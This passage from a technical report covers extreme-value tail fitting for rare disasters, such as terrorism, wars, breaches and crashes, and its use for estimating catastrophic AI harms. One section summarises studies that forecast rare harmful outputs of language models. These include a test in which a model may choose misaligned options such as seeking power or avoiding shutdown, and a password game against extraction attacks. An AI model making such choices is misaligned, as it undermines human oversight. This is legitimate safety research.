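| Analysts | Model | Threshold (deaths) | Chance of such an attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset and Woodard | Power law | estimated each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |
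| Clauset and Woodard | Power law | 10 | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Stretched exponential | 10 | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Lognormal | 10 | 11% | 6% to 17% |
| Reich and Porter | GPD | 10 | 9% | 3% to 18% |
| Reich and Porter | GPD | 50 | 1% | 0% to 7% |
| Reich and Porter | GPD | 100 | about 0% | 0% to 0.2% |

Estimates for the same event from the same database range from 35% to almost zero, even though the extrapolation ratio is only 5.5. Statistical tests could not distinguish between the power law, the stretched exponential and the lognormal. As the threshold rose, the GPD's ξ fell from 0.56 (853 exceedances) to 0.34 (102) and then to −0.03 (33).

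Standard practice would have favoured the worst of these fits, the one with a threshold of 100. A mean excess plot suggested that 10 was too low and that 100 was clearly high enough, and Reich and Porter recommended the higher threshold as the conservative choice. But the fit at 100 gave a near-zero probability to an attack that had already happened, and the upper end of the interval for that probability was only 0.2%.

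Reich and Porter suggest that the 2001 attack may have come from a different process than the others. They draw an analogy with rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms produce most of the rain but tropical storms produce most of the extremes, and they doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to the one in 2001. They may be right, but an analyst in 2000 would have had no attack from that second process in the data, and the fitted tail would have been just as misleading either way.

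The attack's large lead over the next deadliest is not strong evidence of a separate process. For a pure power law, the chance that the largest event is at least r times the second largest is

r^(−1/ξ)

however many events there are. With r at 5.5 and ξ at 0.71, it is about 9%. A gap that wide is unusual but not extraordinary.

Including the attack barely changes the power-law fit, because it is one of about 1,000 exceedances. Clauset and Woodard included it when they forecast the following decade, and leaving it out of the fit would lower the forecast probability by only about one percentage point. With 33 exceedances, a single extreme event would probably change the fit much more, as it did when one harm of $250 million raised the example record's ξ from 0.8 to 1.2.

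The researchers chose the target because it had happened, so this was not a fair test of forecasting. Clauset and Woodard partly dealt with this by also fitting only attacks from before 1998, which gave a probability of 48% over the same 40 years. That is impressive for a fit to data that end more than three years before the attack, but the early records cover mainly international attacks, and the probability for international attacks alone can't really be higher than the 35% for attacks of every kind. Fitting each type of weapon separately raised the total to 56%, and a different database gave 53%. How events were grouped therefore changed the answer about as much as the choice between a power law and a stretched exponential.

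The published intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) applied Clauset and Woodard's method to simulated data in six set-ups. In four of them, the 90% intervals for the probability of a catastrophic attack contained the true value about as often as intended. In the other two, they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time. One of those two set-ups used data that followed a GPD, and the method tended to choose too low a threshold and too heavy a tail.

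In another comment on the paper, Schoenberg (2013) suggested that the attack might be an outlier after all under a tempered power law. Schoenberg also pointed out that attacks probably cluster in time, as earthquakes do, and that a good fit to their sizes does not show that the attacks are independent.

### A forecast for 2012 to 2021

Clauset and Woodard also published a forecast before its outcome was known, which is rare in this field. They estimated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths between 2012 and 2021, for three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks:

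| Deadly attacks a year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

No single attack reached that size by the usual counts. The deadliest was probably the Islamic State's massacre of Iraqi recruits at Camp Speicher in June 2014, which killed up to 1,700 people. But the result depends partly on what counts as one event. Cetorelli and colleagues (2017) estimated that about 3,100 Yazidis died when the Islamic State attacked the Sinjar area of Iraq that August. They died over several days and in many places, about half of them from hunger, thirst or injuries on Mount Sinjar.

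With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the probability of a decade without a catastrophic one was 81% under the lognormal and 54% under the power law, so the outcome favours the lognormal by a factor of only 1.5. With 10,000 attacks a year, the probability under the power law would have been just 6%, and the factor would be more than 6. Attacks rose sharply around 2014, mainly because of wars in Iraq, Syria and other countries, so the true annual number of attacks was probably between these two. The outcome was consistent with the forecast, but this was a weak test because few outcomes would have contradicted it.

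Even a forecaster who knew the exact tail would have needed to predict the number of attacks. Increasing that number from 400 to 10,000 a year raises the power-law forecast from 12% to 94%, a much larger difference than the one between models. Forecasts of AI harms have the same problem because AI use is growing so quickly.

### Wars after 1939

Richardson's original data ended in 1945, so later wars are a new test of his claims. Clauset adds nearly 60 years of data and finds that both the power law and the constant rate still fit. This is one of the longest periods over which a fitted tail has held up, though the added years contain few very large wars.

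The post-war period allows a stricter test of the rate. Clauset calls a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, as a quarter of the wars in the data did. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. At that rate, the next 64 years would have had about ten, but there were five. If the underlying rate never changed, the chance that five or fewer of the 24 large wars would start in the later period is about 10%.

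Even that figure overstates the evidence for a real decline, because scholars chose the dividing line after seeing that the later period was quieter. Clauset avoids this problem by looking for a similarly quiet period anywhere in simulated histories with constant risks. A 64-year period with no more than five large wars appears in 62% of them.

Clauset then calculated how long the peace would have to last to be convincing evidence of change. If large wars continued at the post-war rate of one every 12.8 years, it would take about 100 more years from 2003. If there were none, it would take only a few decades less. Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion. In their data, conflicts with more than 5 million deaths were on average 93 years apart, so they considered 60 years without one far too short to show that such conflicts had become less likely.

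Efforts to prevent war may still have had some effect. Clauset says only that any change can't have been dramatic, and calls it a mystery that the pattern has stayed so stable while populations, weapons and the number of states have changed so much. Under the model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years is 43%. No one could collect enough data within a lifetime to confirm or refute that figure.

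Judging AI safety measures by counting severe harms would involve the same delay. Suppose a new policy halved the frequency of harms above $10 million in the example record, from 0.74 to 0.37 a year. Even if the old rate were known exactly, the fall would typically take about 15 years to become statistically significant at the 5% level.

Some of the disagreement about war comes from how researchers measure it. Dividing deaths by world population nearly always makes wars appear to decline, because the population has grown so much. Clauset argues that this assumes, with little evidence, that war deaths rise in proportion to population. Dividing AI harms by the amount of AI use involves a similar assumption.

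### Estimated upper limits and larger events

A negative ξ or a truncated tail gives an upper limit that a single larger event can disprove. This happened with the fits to both aviation accidents and data breaches.

Das and Dey's aviation data cover 1982 to 2014. At their chosen threshold of 24 deaths, the fit has a σ of 93.4 and a ξ of −0.186, so the most deaths possible in one accident is

24 + 93.4/0.186 ≈ 526

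But 583 people died when two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, five years before the data begin, so the fit rules out a death toll that had already occurred. The data also appear to omit the 1985 crash of Japan Airlines Flight 123, which killed 520 people, since no accident in them killed many more than 350. The US agency that keeps the database does not record every foreign accident.

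The same fit did much better over ten years. Das and Dey estimated that an accident with at least 273 deaths happens about once a decade, with a 95% interval of 226 to 304 deaths. The deadliest airliner loss from 2015 to 2024 was the 2015 bombing of a Russian jet over Egypt, which killed 224 people. The fit implied a 37% chance that no accident in a decade would kill 273 or more, so this result is unremarkable. The accuracy of the ten-year estimate was not evidence that the upper limit was right.

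Data breaches are closer to AI harms. In *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) fitted an extremely heavy but truncated power law to breaches from 2000 to 2015. Its exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which corresponds to a rise in ξ from about 1.8 to 2.7. They estimated the largest possible breach at about 200 million records and expected this limit to grow by half over the next five years.

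Within two years, Yahoo disclosed that a 2013 breach had affected all of its roughly 3 billion accounts, 15 times the estimated limit. The breach happened well before the data ended, but nobody except perhaps the attackers knew its size, so the apparent end of the tail was at least partly a result of late reporting.

A simpler model would have made Yahoo's breach less surprising. Maillart and Sornette had fitted a power law with no upper limit to breaches from 2000 to 2008, with an exponent of about 0.7. The largest known breach in 2007 was at the retailer TJX, with nearly 94 million card records. Under that exponent, about 9% of breaches larger than TJX's would be at least as large as Yahoo's. The unlimited model can't be right about the most extreme sizes, since the number of accounts is finite, but it was safer for forecasting the next few years. An analyst who sees AI losses level off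 at some amount should ask how many large losses victims have yet to report.

### Cyber losses and changing tails

Financial losses from cyber incidents are even harder to determine than the number of stolen records. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) uses three databases. The largest has 111,253 incidents, but only 5,789, about 5%, have a known financial loss. Another contains 2,123 cyber losses, each above $100,000, from a collection of operational losses. The third covers 6,733 data breaches and has no financial figures.

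In most cases, Eling and colleagues estimated a tail so heavy that both the mean and the variance are infinite. They also found that the number of malicious incidents grew exponentially over two decades and that their tail became heavier, while the tail for incidents caused by negligence stayed the same or became lighter. Because the number of small losses grew as well, the overall distribution of losses did not shift significantly towards larger amounts, and an analyst who checked only the typical loss would have missed the change in the tail.

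Earlier studies of cyber incidents disagreed about such trends. According to Eling and colleagues' review, Maillart and Sornette found rapid growth until July 2006 and stability afterwards. One later study found no trend in the size or frequency of breaches between 2005 and 2015, while another found that the number of incidents rose in the same period. A fourth found stable losses until 2014 and then rapid growth. Differences in data and methods probably explain much of the disagreement, but these findings still give reason not to treat a few quiet years as a settled pattern.

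### The 99.9% rule for bank capital

Banking regulators once required a calculation close to the one an AI assessor would make. Under the Basel II rules of 2004, large banks could use their own models to set the capital they held against operational losses, such as those from fraud, lawsuits and system failures. The capital had to cover total losses in all but one year in a thousand. But the rules required only five years of a bank's own loss data, or three at first. Banks could add outside data and expert scenarios.

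The example record, which also covers five years, shows why this was so difficult. With heavy tails, the worst annual total usually consists mostly of one loss, so the quantile formula for a single harm gives a good idea of the problem. The fitted once-in-1,000-years harm is $2.3 billion, but it falls to $190 million if ξ is one standard error lower and rises to $34 billion if ξ is one standard error higher. Adding a single large loss to its records, or moving its threshold, could change a bank's required capital severalfold.

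Tails fitted to real losses were at least as heavy. In 2004, Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy fitted GPDs to losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee, which writes these rules. His estimate of ξ was above 1 in six of the eight business lines.

Johanna Nešlehová, Paul Embrechts and Valérie Chavez-Demoulin describe the consequences of an infinite mean in *Infinite mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (2006). The LDA, or loss distribution approach, combines a model of how often losses happen with a model of their size, much as the peaks-over-threshold method does. When ξ is above 1, combining separate risks no longer reduces the capital a bank needs, which is the same problem an insurer has when it pools heavy-tailed policies.

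This follows from the power law. Suppose two independent business units have the same tail. A very large combined loss almost always comes from just one of them, so the chance of passing a high level x is about twice as large for the pair as for one unit. Since the chance falls in proportion to x^(−1/ξ), keeping it at 0.1% means multiplying the capital for one unit by

2^ξ

If ξ is 0.8, two units together need 1.7 times the capital of one, so merging them saves money. If ξ is 1.2, they need 2.3 times as much, which is 15% more than their separate requirements combined. A bank could then lower its reported risk by measuring each unit separately.

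Nešlehová and colleagues showed that mixing bank losses from different processes, or adding a few unusually large ones, can push the estimated shape parameter above 1, which implies an infinite mean, even when most of the data have a lighter tail. They did not conclude that bank losses have an infinite mean, and they urged analysts to investigate such an estimate before using it to set capital.

The Basel Committee proposed dropping the internal models in March 2016 and adopted a single standard formula in December 2017. It objected that the models were complex and that banks used such different methods that their capital was hard to compare. The new formula depends mainly on a bank's income and can also include its average annual losses over ten years, so the bank does not have to estimate a 1-in-1,000-year loss.

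Past losses were also sometimes a poor guide to new kinds of loss. In 2014, Bank of America agreed to pay $16.65 billion to settle claims over mortgage securities sold before the financial crisis, but records from the early 2000s contained few similar losses.

Insurers can deal with an infinite mean more directly by limiting what they pay. Albrecher and Beirlant describe reinsurance contracts that cover each claim above an amount M, up to a maximum payment of L. The expected payment for a claim is the area under its exceedance curve from M to M + L. That area is finite whatever ξ is, because the contract doesn't cover the part of the tail above M + L. Someone still bears the loss above that limit, and in an AI catastrophe it would usually be the victims or the public.

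### Extrapolation to human extinction

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson applied the same reasoning to disasters that would kill nearly everyone. He considered what power laws fitted to past disasters, including wars and earthquakes, might imply about such events. When ξ is above 1, most of the expected deaths come from the largest disasters, so Hanson argued for paying more attention to them and for considering refuges where a small number of people could survive.

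In a later conference abstract on their epidemic data, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity now has a return period of less than 12,000 years, even if a vaccine or treatment becomes available within a year. Such a pandemic would be roughly 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza. Its estimated return period is more than 30 times as long as the record used to fit the tail.

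Cirillo and Taleb's unadjusted generalized Pareto distribution for war deaths implies that a conflict will kill more than 7.2 billion people, the world's population in 2015, about once in 15,000 years. The curve must fail somewhere between the 73 million deaths of the Second World War and that figure, but the data do not show where.

In a world of 7.2 billion people, a disaster that killed 99% would leave 72 million alive, probably enough for humanity to recover. The death toll would be only 1% lower than in an extinction, so the two are almost equally frequent under a power law for deaths. But killing the last 72 million people, some of them on remote islands or in isolated communities, could be far harder than killing the rest. An estimate of extinction risk therefore depends on how likely the survivors are to die too, and past death tolls provide almost no information about that.

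Historical data may also understate the danger. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a modern war could spread across the world and involve weapons that earlier armies lacked. A tail fitted to 2,000 years of conflict combines data from periods when a global catastrophe was physically impossible with data from a period when it may be possible.

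Hanson's case for paying more attention to the largest disasters does not depend on an exact return period. But no later record can test the extinction estimate the way the 2001 attack tested the terrorism fits. Anyone who can check the record lives in a world where extinction has not happened, so even a long history of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

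## Extrapolation tests on AI model behaviour and vehicle near misses

Researchers can test an extrapolation about an AI model much faster than one about wars, because they can run the model as often as they like. They have tested forecasts of rare, unwanted responses from language models this way, and the forecasts did well on some kinds of query and badly on others. Engineers have also used near misses to estimate how often vehicles crash, and some have compared their estimates with crash records.

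### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query a thousand times and then give a harmful answer on the next attempt. A test with 1,000 queries can easily miss failures that appear once users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast these failures from a small test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which developed the models they tested.

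Their method starts from the probability p that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even if every response in the test was harmless, since a query with a p of one in 1,000 is closer to causing a failure than one with a p of one in a billion. Each query gets a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, so a forecast score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The analyst then does the following:

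1. Score every query in the test set and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Estimate what share of all queries would score above each of them. For the third highest of 1,000, this is about 3 in 1,000.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries.

A straight line on this scale is an exponential tail, which is a GPD with a ξ of 0. The analyst therefore estimates only a slope and an intercept, and avoids estimating ξ, the largest source of sampling error in the example record. However, the forecast then depends on ξ being 0 for these scores. Jones and colleagues have no proof that it is, and argue by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training.

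Under this assumption, −log p for the worst query falls as a power of n. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by 2/3. If this pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 has a p of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 has a p of about one in 60.

### Results for harmful answers and misaligned choices

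In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested four models. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. In most tests, p was the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute without generating any responses.

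The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fits a lognormal distribution to −log p using all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The team also forecast two other quantities. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

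| Quantity | Line through the top ten scores | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last quantity matters because risk can add up across queries that each look safe. If 100,000 queries each had a one-in-50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one would be 86%.

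The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

In a second experiment, a single model answered multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers varied the instructions a business might give the model and forecast the highest probability of the misaligned choice. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal. The advantage was smaller, 0.14 against 0.18, in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast, when no instruction in the test set had made the misaligned choice more likely than not.

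Jones and colleagues extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six. They think the method would extend that far, but they found that it tended to overestimate the risk, and that the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further. They did not test the case where real users send different kinds of queries from those in the test, as people trying to defeat a model's safeguards probably would.

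### Rare inputs and training models to be predictable

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines why these forecasts go wrong. Part of the error is noise that affects every model in the same way. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but its true rarity varies between samples and averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The fitted line is therefore too steep on average, so the forecast tends to be too high.

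Other errors depend on the model. If the scores have a heavier tail than the exponential, the line falls below the true values. It also falls below them if a rare kind of query is missing from the test set but common enough to appear after release, much as a dangerous process can be missing from a short record of harms.

The forecasts did badly on real conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's messages to chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the target set was only eight times as large as the test set.

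They changed the model through training, which can alter its scores, because no forecaster can predict scores on rare inputs if the common inputs carry little information about them. At each step, they split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large target set, made a forecast, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. This training could also make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In an early run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a risk score.

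One experiment was a game in which the model had to keep a password secret. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a target set of 891 usually contained at least one. The new training method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which reduces the size of a typical error by a factor of about 8. Training the model simply to resist the attacks cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a navigation task with rare traps, the new method did no better than ordinary training (a factor of 14 against 15) until the researchers also corrected each forecast for its usual bias. The factors were then 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

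A version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of toxic prompts.

These results are for models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the new test sets contained the same kinds of input as the training sets. Training also requires scores for a target set as large as the one the developer wants to forecast. A developer can use the method to make later forecasts more reliable and with fewer resources, but not to discover a kind of attack that nobody has thought to include.

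### Near misses as a measure of severity

Vehicle safety engineers have a similar problem with rare events. US roads had 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues). By the 3/n rule, an automated fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) points out that developers can't repeat that much driving before every software release. It uses near misses to estimate the crash rate from far fewer miles.

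The simplest measure of a near miss is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Another is the brake threat number, the deceleration needed to avoid a crash divided by the most the vehicle can achieve. If a car travelling at 20 metres a second is 40 metres from a stationary obstacle, the time to collision is 2 seconds. Stopping in time requires a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, so if the car can manage 8, the brake threat number is about 0.6. When the obstacle is 25 metres away, the time to collision is 1.25 seconds and the brake threat number is 1, which means that at any shorter distance braking can't prevent the crash.

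Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, explain how to fit the tail. The analyst puts a minus sign in front of each time to collision, so that more dangerous encounters have higher values, and fits a GPD above a threshold. A crash is any value of 0 or more. With a threshold of −1.5 seconds, the share of near misses that become crashes is the GPD's survival function at an excess of 1.5:

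(1 + 1.5ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Multiplying this share by the number of near misses a year gives the crash rate. If σ is 0.3 seconds and ξ is −0.1, about one near miss in 1,000 becomes a crash, compared with one in 150 if ξ is 0. If ξ is −0.2, the tail ends exactly at the crash point and the fit implies that crashes never happen.

A large sample can separate these cases. With 500 near misses, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.04, so values of 0 and −0.2 would both be unlikely. With 50, it would be about 0.13, and the analyst could not rule out either value. Researchers can collect hundreds of near misses from vehicles, but not hundreds of large AI harms.

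### Comparisons with observed crashes

The most direct test used 250,000 kilometres of human driving. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) found that their estimates for rear-end collisions were reasonable compared with crash statistics. The threshold still affected the estimates, and according to Åsljung, fitting only the most extreme events implied that the drivers were much safer than average. The researchers thought this plausible because the drivers were trained test drivers, but that explanation came after the result.

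The estimates were also more credible with a measure based on the point where a crash becomes unavoidable, such as the brake threat number, than with time to collision. In later simulations of cars cutting in ahead of an automated vehicle, a measure that predicted the other car's movement produced four times as many failures as one calculated afterwards from what actually happened. An analyst who changes the definition of a crash can therefore change the estimated rate severalfold before fitting a model.

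Liu and colleagues compared crash estimates from simulated traffic with police records for five junctions in Leeds. Estimates extrapolated from near misses in a machine-learning model of driver behaviour were in line with the records. A standard rule-based simulator gave no meaningful estimate. Counting the crashes in the machine-learning simulation also gave poor results, so its near misses were more realistic than its crashes. But three years of records at one junction are a weak check. If a junction had three crashes in that time, the 95% interval for its annual rate would run from 0.2 to 2.9.

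Those comparisons involved human driving, real or simulated. For automated vehicles, *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions* (Alozi and Hussein, 2022) estimated 2.3 to 3.7 collisions with pedestrians per million kilometres. A later crash record suggests that this is too high, at least for one fleet. Waymo's vehicles drove about 50 million miles (80 million kilometres) without a human driver and had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to the insurance news site Carrier Management (2026). At the estimated rate, they would have hit 185 to 300 pedestrians. The comparison is rough, because the vehicles, cities and years may differ and some light contacts may not count as reportable. *Rise of the machines*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that produced the record, found that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of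 human drivers in the same areas and years.

Few other companies' vehicles could provide such a check. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. Many studies instead judge a near-miss model by how well it fits the near misses. For example, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) used Waymo's sensor data in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* and preferred the model that scored best on statistical fit. A good fit to the near misses does not establish that the curve is right at the crash point.

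Near misses can also differ from crashes in kind. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied extreme value methods to a US study that recorded ordinary drivers in 100 cars and found a severe discrepancy in the near misses where a driver almost hit the vehicle ahead. An alert driver who brakes late may have many near misses and few crashes, while a distracted driver may crash without braking. An automated vehicle that fails to detect an object could also hit it without recording a near miss.

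### Differences from records of AI harm

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and target queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum showed in the password game how much this matters. When they took the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the target prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. A five-year record of AI harms mixes several distributions, and an analyst can't sample harms from next year's conditions.

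The tests also measure a continuous quantity for every query or encounter, even when nothing goes wrong. An analyst can still learn from a thousand harmless responses how the highest probabilities grow. Incident records leave out the millions of uneventful uses, so an analyst can't tell how close any of them came to disaster. Vehicle engineers also know where on their scale a crash occurs, but a list of fraud losses doesn't show the point at which an AI failure would become a catastrophe.

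With 100,000 queries for each substance, Jones and colleagues could also check a forecast for 10,000 queries nine times on separate data. The checks found both accurate forecasts and errors, including an underestimate for every model on the toxic prompts. A similar underestimate in a fit to AI harms could go unnoticed until a catastrophe happened.

The extrapolation distances are easier to compare than the data. The forecasts of model behaviour covered queries 10 to 900 times as rare as one that appears once in the whole test set. In the example record, equally rare harms would be between about $200 million and $7.6 billion. A forecast for $50 billion would extrapolate further than any of these tests, and would do so with an unknown ξ and a changing population of systems.

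Even if extrapolation succeeded at that distance, it would estimate how likely a harmful event is, not how severe. Jones and colleagues forecast the probability that a model gives a harmful answer, regardless of what the recipient does with it. Near-miss methods usually count a scraped bumper and a fatal collision alike as crashes, and Åsljung leaves severity measures to future work. To estimate damage, an analyst would also need the probability that someone acts on a harmful answer and the distribution of losses when they do.

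In the peaks-over-threshold formula, forecasts of behaviour could therefore improve the estimate of λ, the rate of harmful events, but not the estimate of ξ. A tenfold error in λ changes the estimated frequency of a $25 billion harm by only a factor of ten, which is far less than the uncertainty from ξ in the example record.

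## Judging a catastrophe estimate that rests on a fitted tail

Suppose an analyst tells a reviewer that AI will cause a harm above $50 billion about once in 48,000 years. The figure comes from the example record's fit, with five exceedances a year, a σ of $2 million and a ξ of 0.8. Changing one part of the analysis at a time gives very different answers:

| Analysis | Harms above $50 billion |
|---|---|
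| Original fit | once in 48,000 years |
| Threshold of $250,000 | once in 2,700 years |
| Threshold of $2 million | once in 12 million years |
| ξ at the top of its 95% interval (1.9) | once in 70 years |
| Largest harm removed | once in 260,000 years |
| One harm of $250 million added | once in 1,130 years |
| Lognormal instead of a GPD | once in 6 billion years |
| Upper limit of $1 trillion on any harm | once in 49,000 years |

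(The two threshold rows use the invented fits from the earlier table of thresholds.)

Expressing the estimate as a waiting time of 48,000 years is also misleading, because it assumes that AI use, safeguards and news reporting never change. The same result can be expressed as a chance of about 0.002% in a single year, which at least requires no assumptions about the distant future.

### The checks, in order

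A reviewer should first check how the estimate defines an event and what unit of severity it uses. If either is missing, the estimate has no definite meaning and the review can stop there. The unit will often be missing because, as Giudici and colleagues point out, AI harm data are typically ratings on several scales. They use Gini indices to measure how concentrated severity is, and found the strongest concentration for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. That ranking could help a regulator set priorities, but it doesn't show how often a $50 billion loss would occur.

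The reviewer should next check the number of exceedances and the choice of threshold. With fewer than about 20 exceedances, or with results at only one threshold, the reviewer can't tell whether the estimate is stable. If the estimate changes greatly with the threshold, the analyst should report a range. The analyst should also have decided beforehand how to judge the fit. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a protocol for this for GPD fits to language-model test results. It includes criteria for whether a fit is admissible, matches the data, stays stable across thresholds and shows an effect large enough to matter.

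The analyst should calculate an interval for ξ using the profile likelihood or a similar method, then use it to calculate a range for the catastrophe's frequency. In this example, the estimated waiting time ranges from 70 years to longer than the age of the universe, so the analyst can't justify reporting a single figure. If the interval for ξ includes values of 1 or more, the analyst also can't claim to know the average loss.

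The fourth check is to refit the tail without the largest event. If the conclusion changes, it depends on one report, and the reviewer should find out whether the amount is right and whether AI caused the harm. If the event is genuine, it should stay in the main analysis. Refitting with a plausible larger harm added is just as informative, and it has a much bigger effect in the table.

Rival models matter most when they fit the data equally well. If the lognormal and the GPD then give different estimates at the target, the claim holds only for the chosen model, and the analyst should report both results.

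The extrapolation ratio, which is 2,000 in this example, indicates how strongly the earlier checks can support the estimate. A good fit between $1 million and $25 million is weak evidence about losses of $50 billion, so passing those checks does not validate the estimate.

A stated upper limit has little effect on this frequency, as the last row of the table shows. But when ξ may be 1 or more, the reviewer should reject an average loss that is given without such a limit. The reviewer should also be suspicious of a limit estimated from the recorded harms, as the Yahoo breach showed.

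Finally, the analyst needs an argument that catastrophes would have the same causes as the recorded harms. Without one, the estimate covers only harms of the recorded kinds. If the record consists mostly of fraud, the claim should be about fraud losses above $50 billion, and the frequency of AI catastrophe as a whole remains unknown.

### Claims that survive at each extrapolation ratio

When the ratio is below 1, the target is within the range of the data, and an analyst can defend a frequency with a margin of error. The example fit gives 0.74 harms a year above $10 million, and moving ξ by one standard error in either direction gives a range of 0.4 to 1.0. The record has five such harms in five years, so the analyst can check the curve against a count. Reporting bias and changes in AI can still make the figure wrong for next year.

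Rough claims are still justified up to a ratio of about 10. For a $250 million harm, the same variation in ξ gives a ten-year probability of between 0.5% and 50%. That range is too wide for setting a premium, but it shows that planners should not treat the largest loss so far as the worst they could face. The earlier tests on terrorism and data breaches support this use of heavy-tailed fits.

At ratios in the hundreds or more, the data can't support a frequency estimate or a claim that such harms are negligible. The analyst can still make a conditional statement, such as "if this GPD holds up to $50 billion, the frequency is once in 48,000 years", and can show which assumptions change the answer most. Between ratios of 10 and 100, support for an estimate weakens gradually. California's $1 billion level has a ratio of 40, and a record of 25 harms is far too short to estimate its frequency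 to within a factor of ten.

These bands are a judgement, and no theorem sets their edges. They rest on the example record's errors, a few historical tests and some experiments with language models. In one of those experiments, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) randomly divided a set of reworded harmful requests and used one part to predict risk in the other. If a share q of queries has a probability of harm below some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries is above it is

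1 − q^n

The predictions were reliable, but both parts came from the same source, and the method did not have to extend a curve far beyond its data.

Flood engineering offers a precedent for limiting how far an estimate goes beyond the record. The National Academies' *Improving American River Flood Frequency Analyses* (1999) describes a record of almost 100 years and a goal of estimating at least the 1-in-200-year flood, a return period about twice the length of the record. For the five-year example record, the equivalent is a once-in-10-years harm, which the fit puts at $56 million, or a ratio of 2.2. A harm above $50 billion has a return period nearly 10,000 times the length of the record.

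The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has sponsored research into extending the analysis to much rarer floods, "beyond current consensus limits". The Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis*, a dam safety guide, has separate sections on limits to extrapolation and on using several methods. The USGS's *Application of at-site peak-streamflow frequency analyses for very low annual exceedance probabilities* uses "very low" to mean an annual probability below about 0.001. The example fit reaches that level at $2.3 billion, a ratio of about 90.

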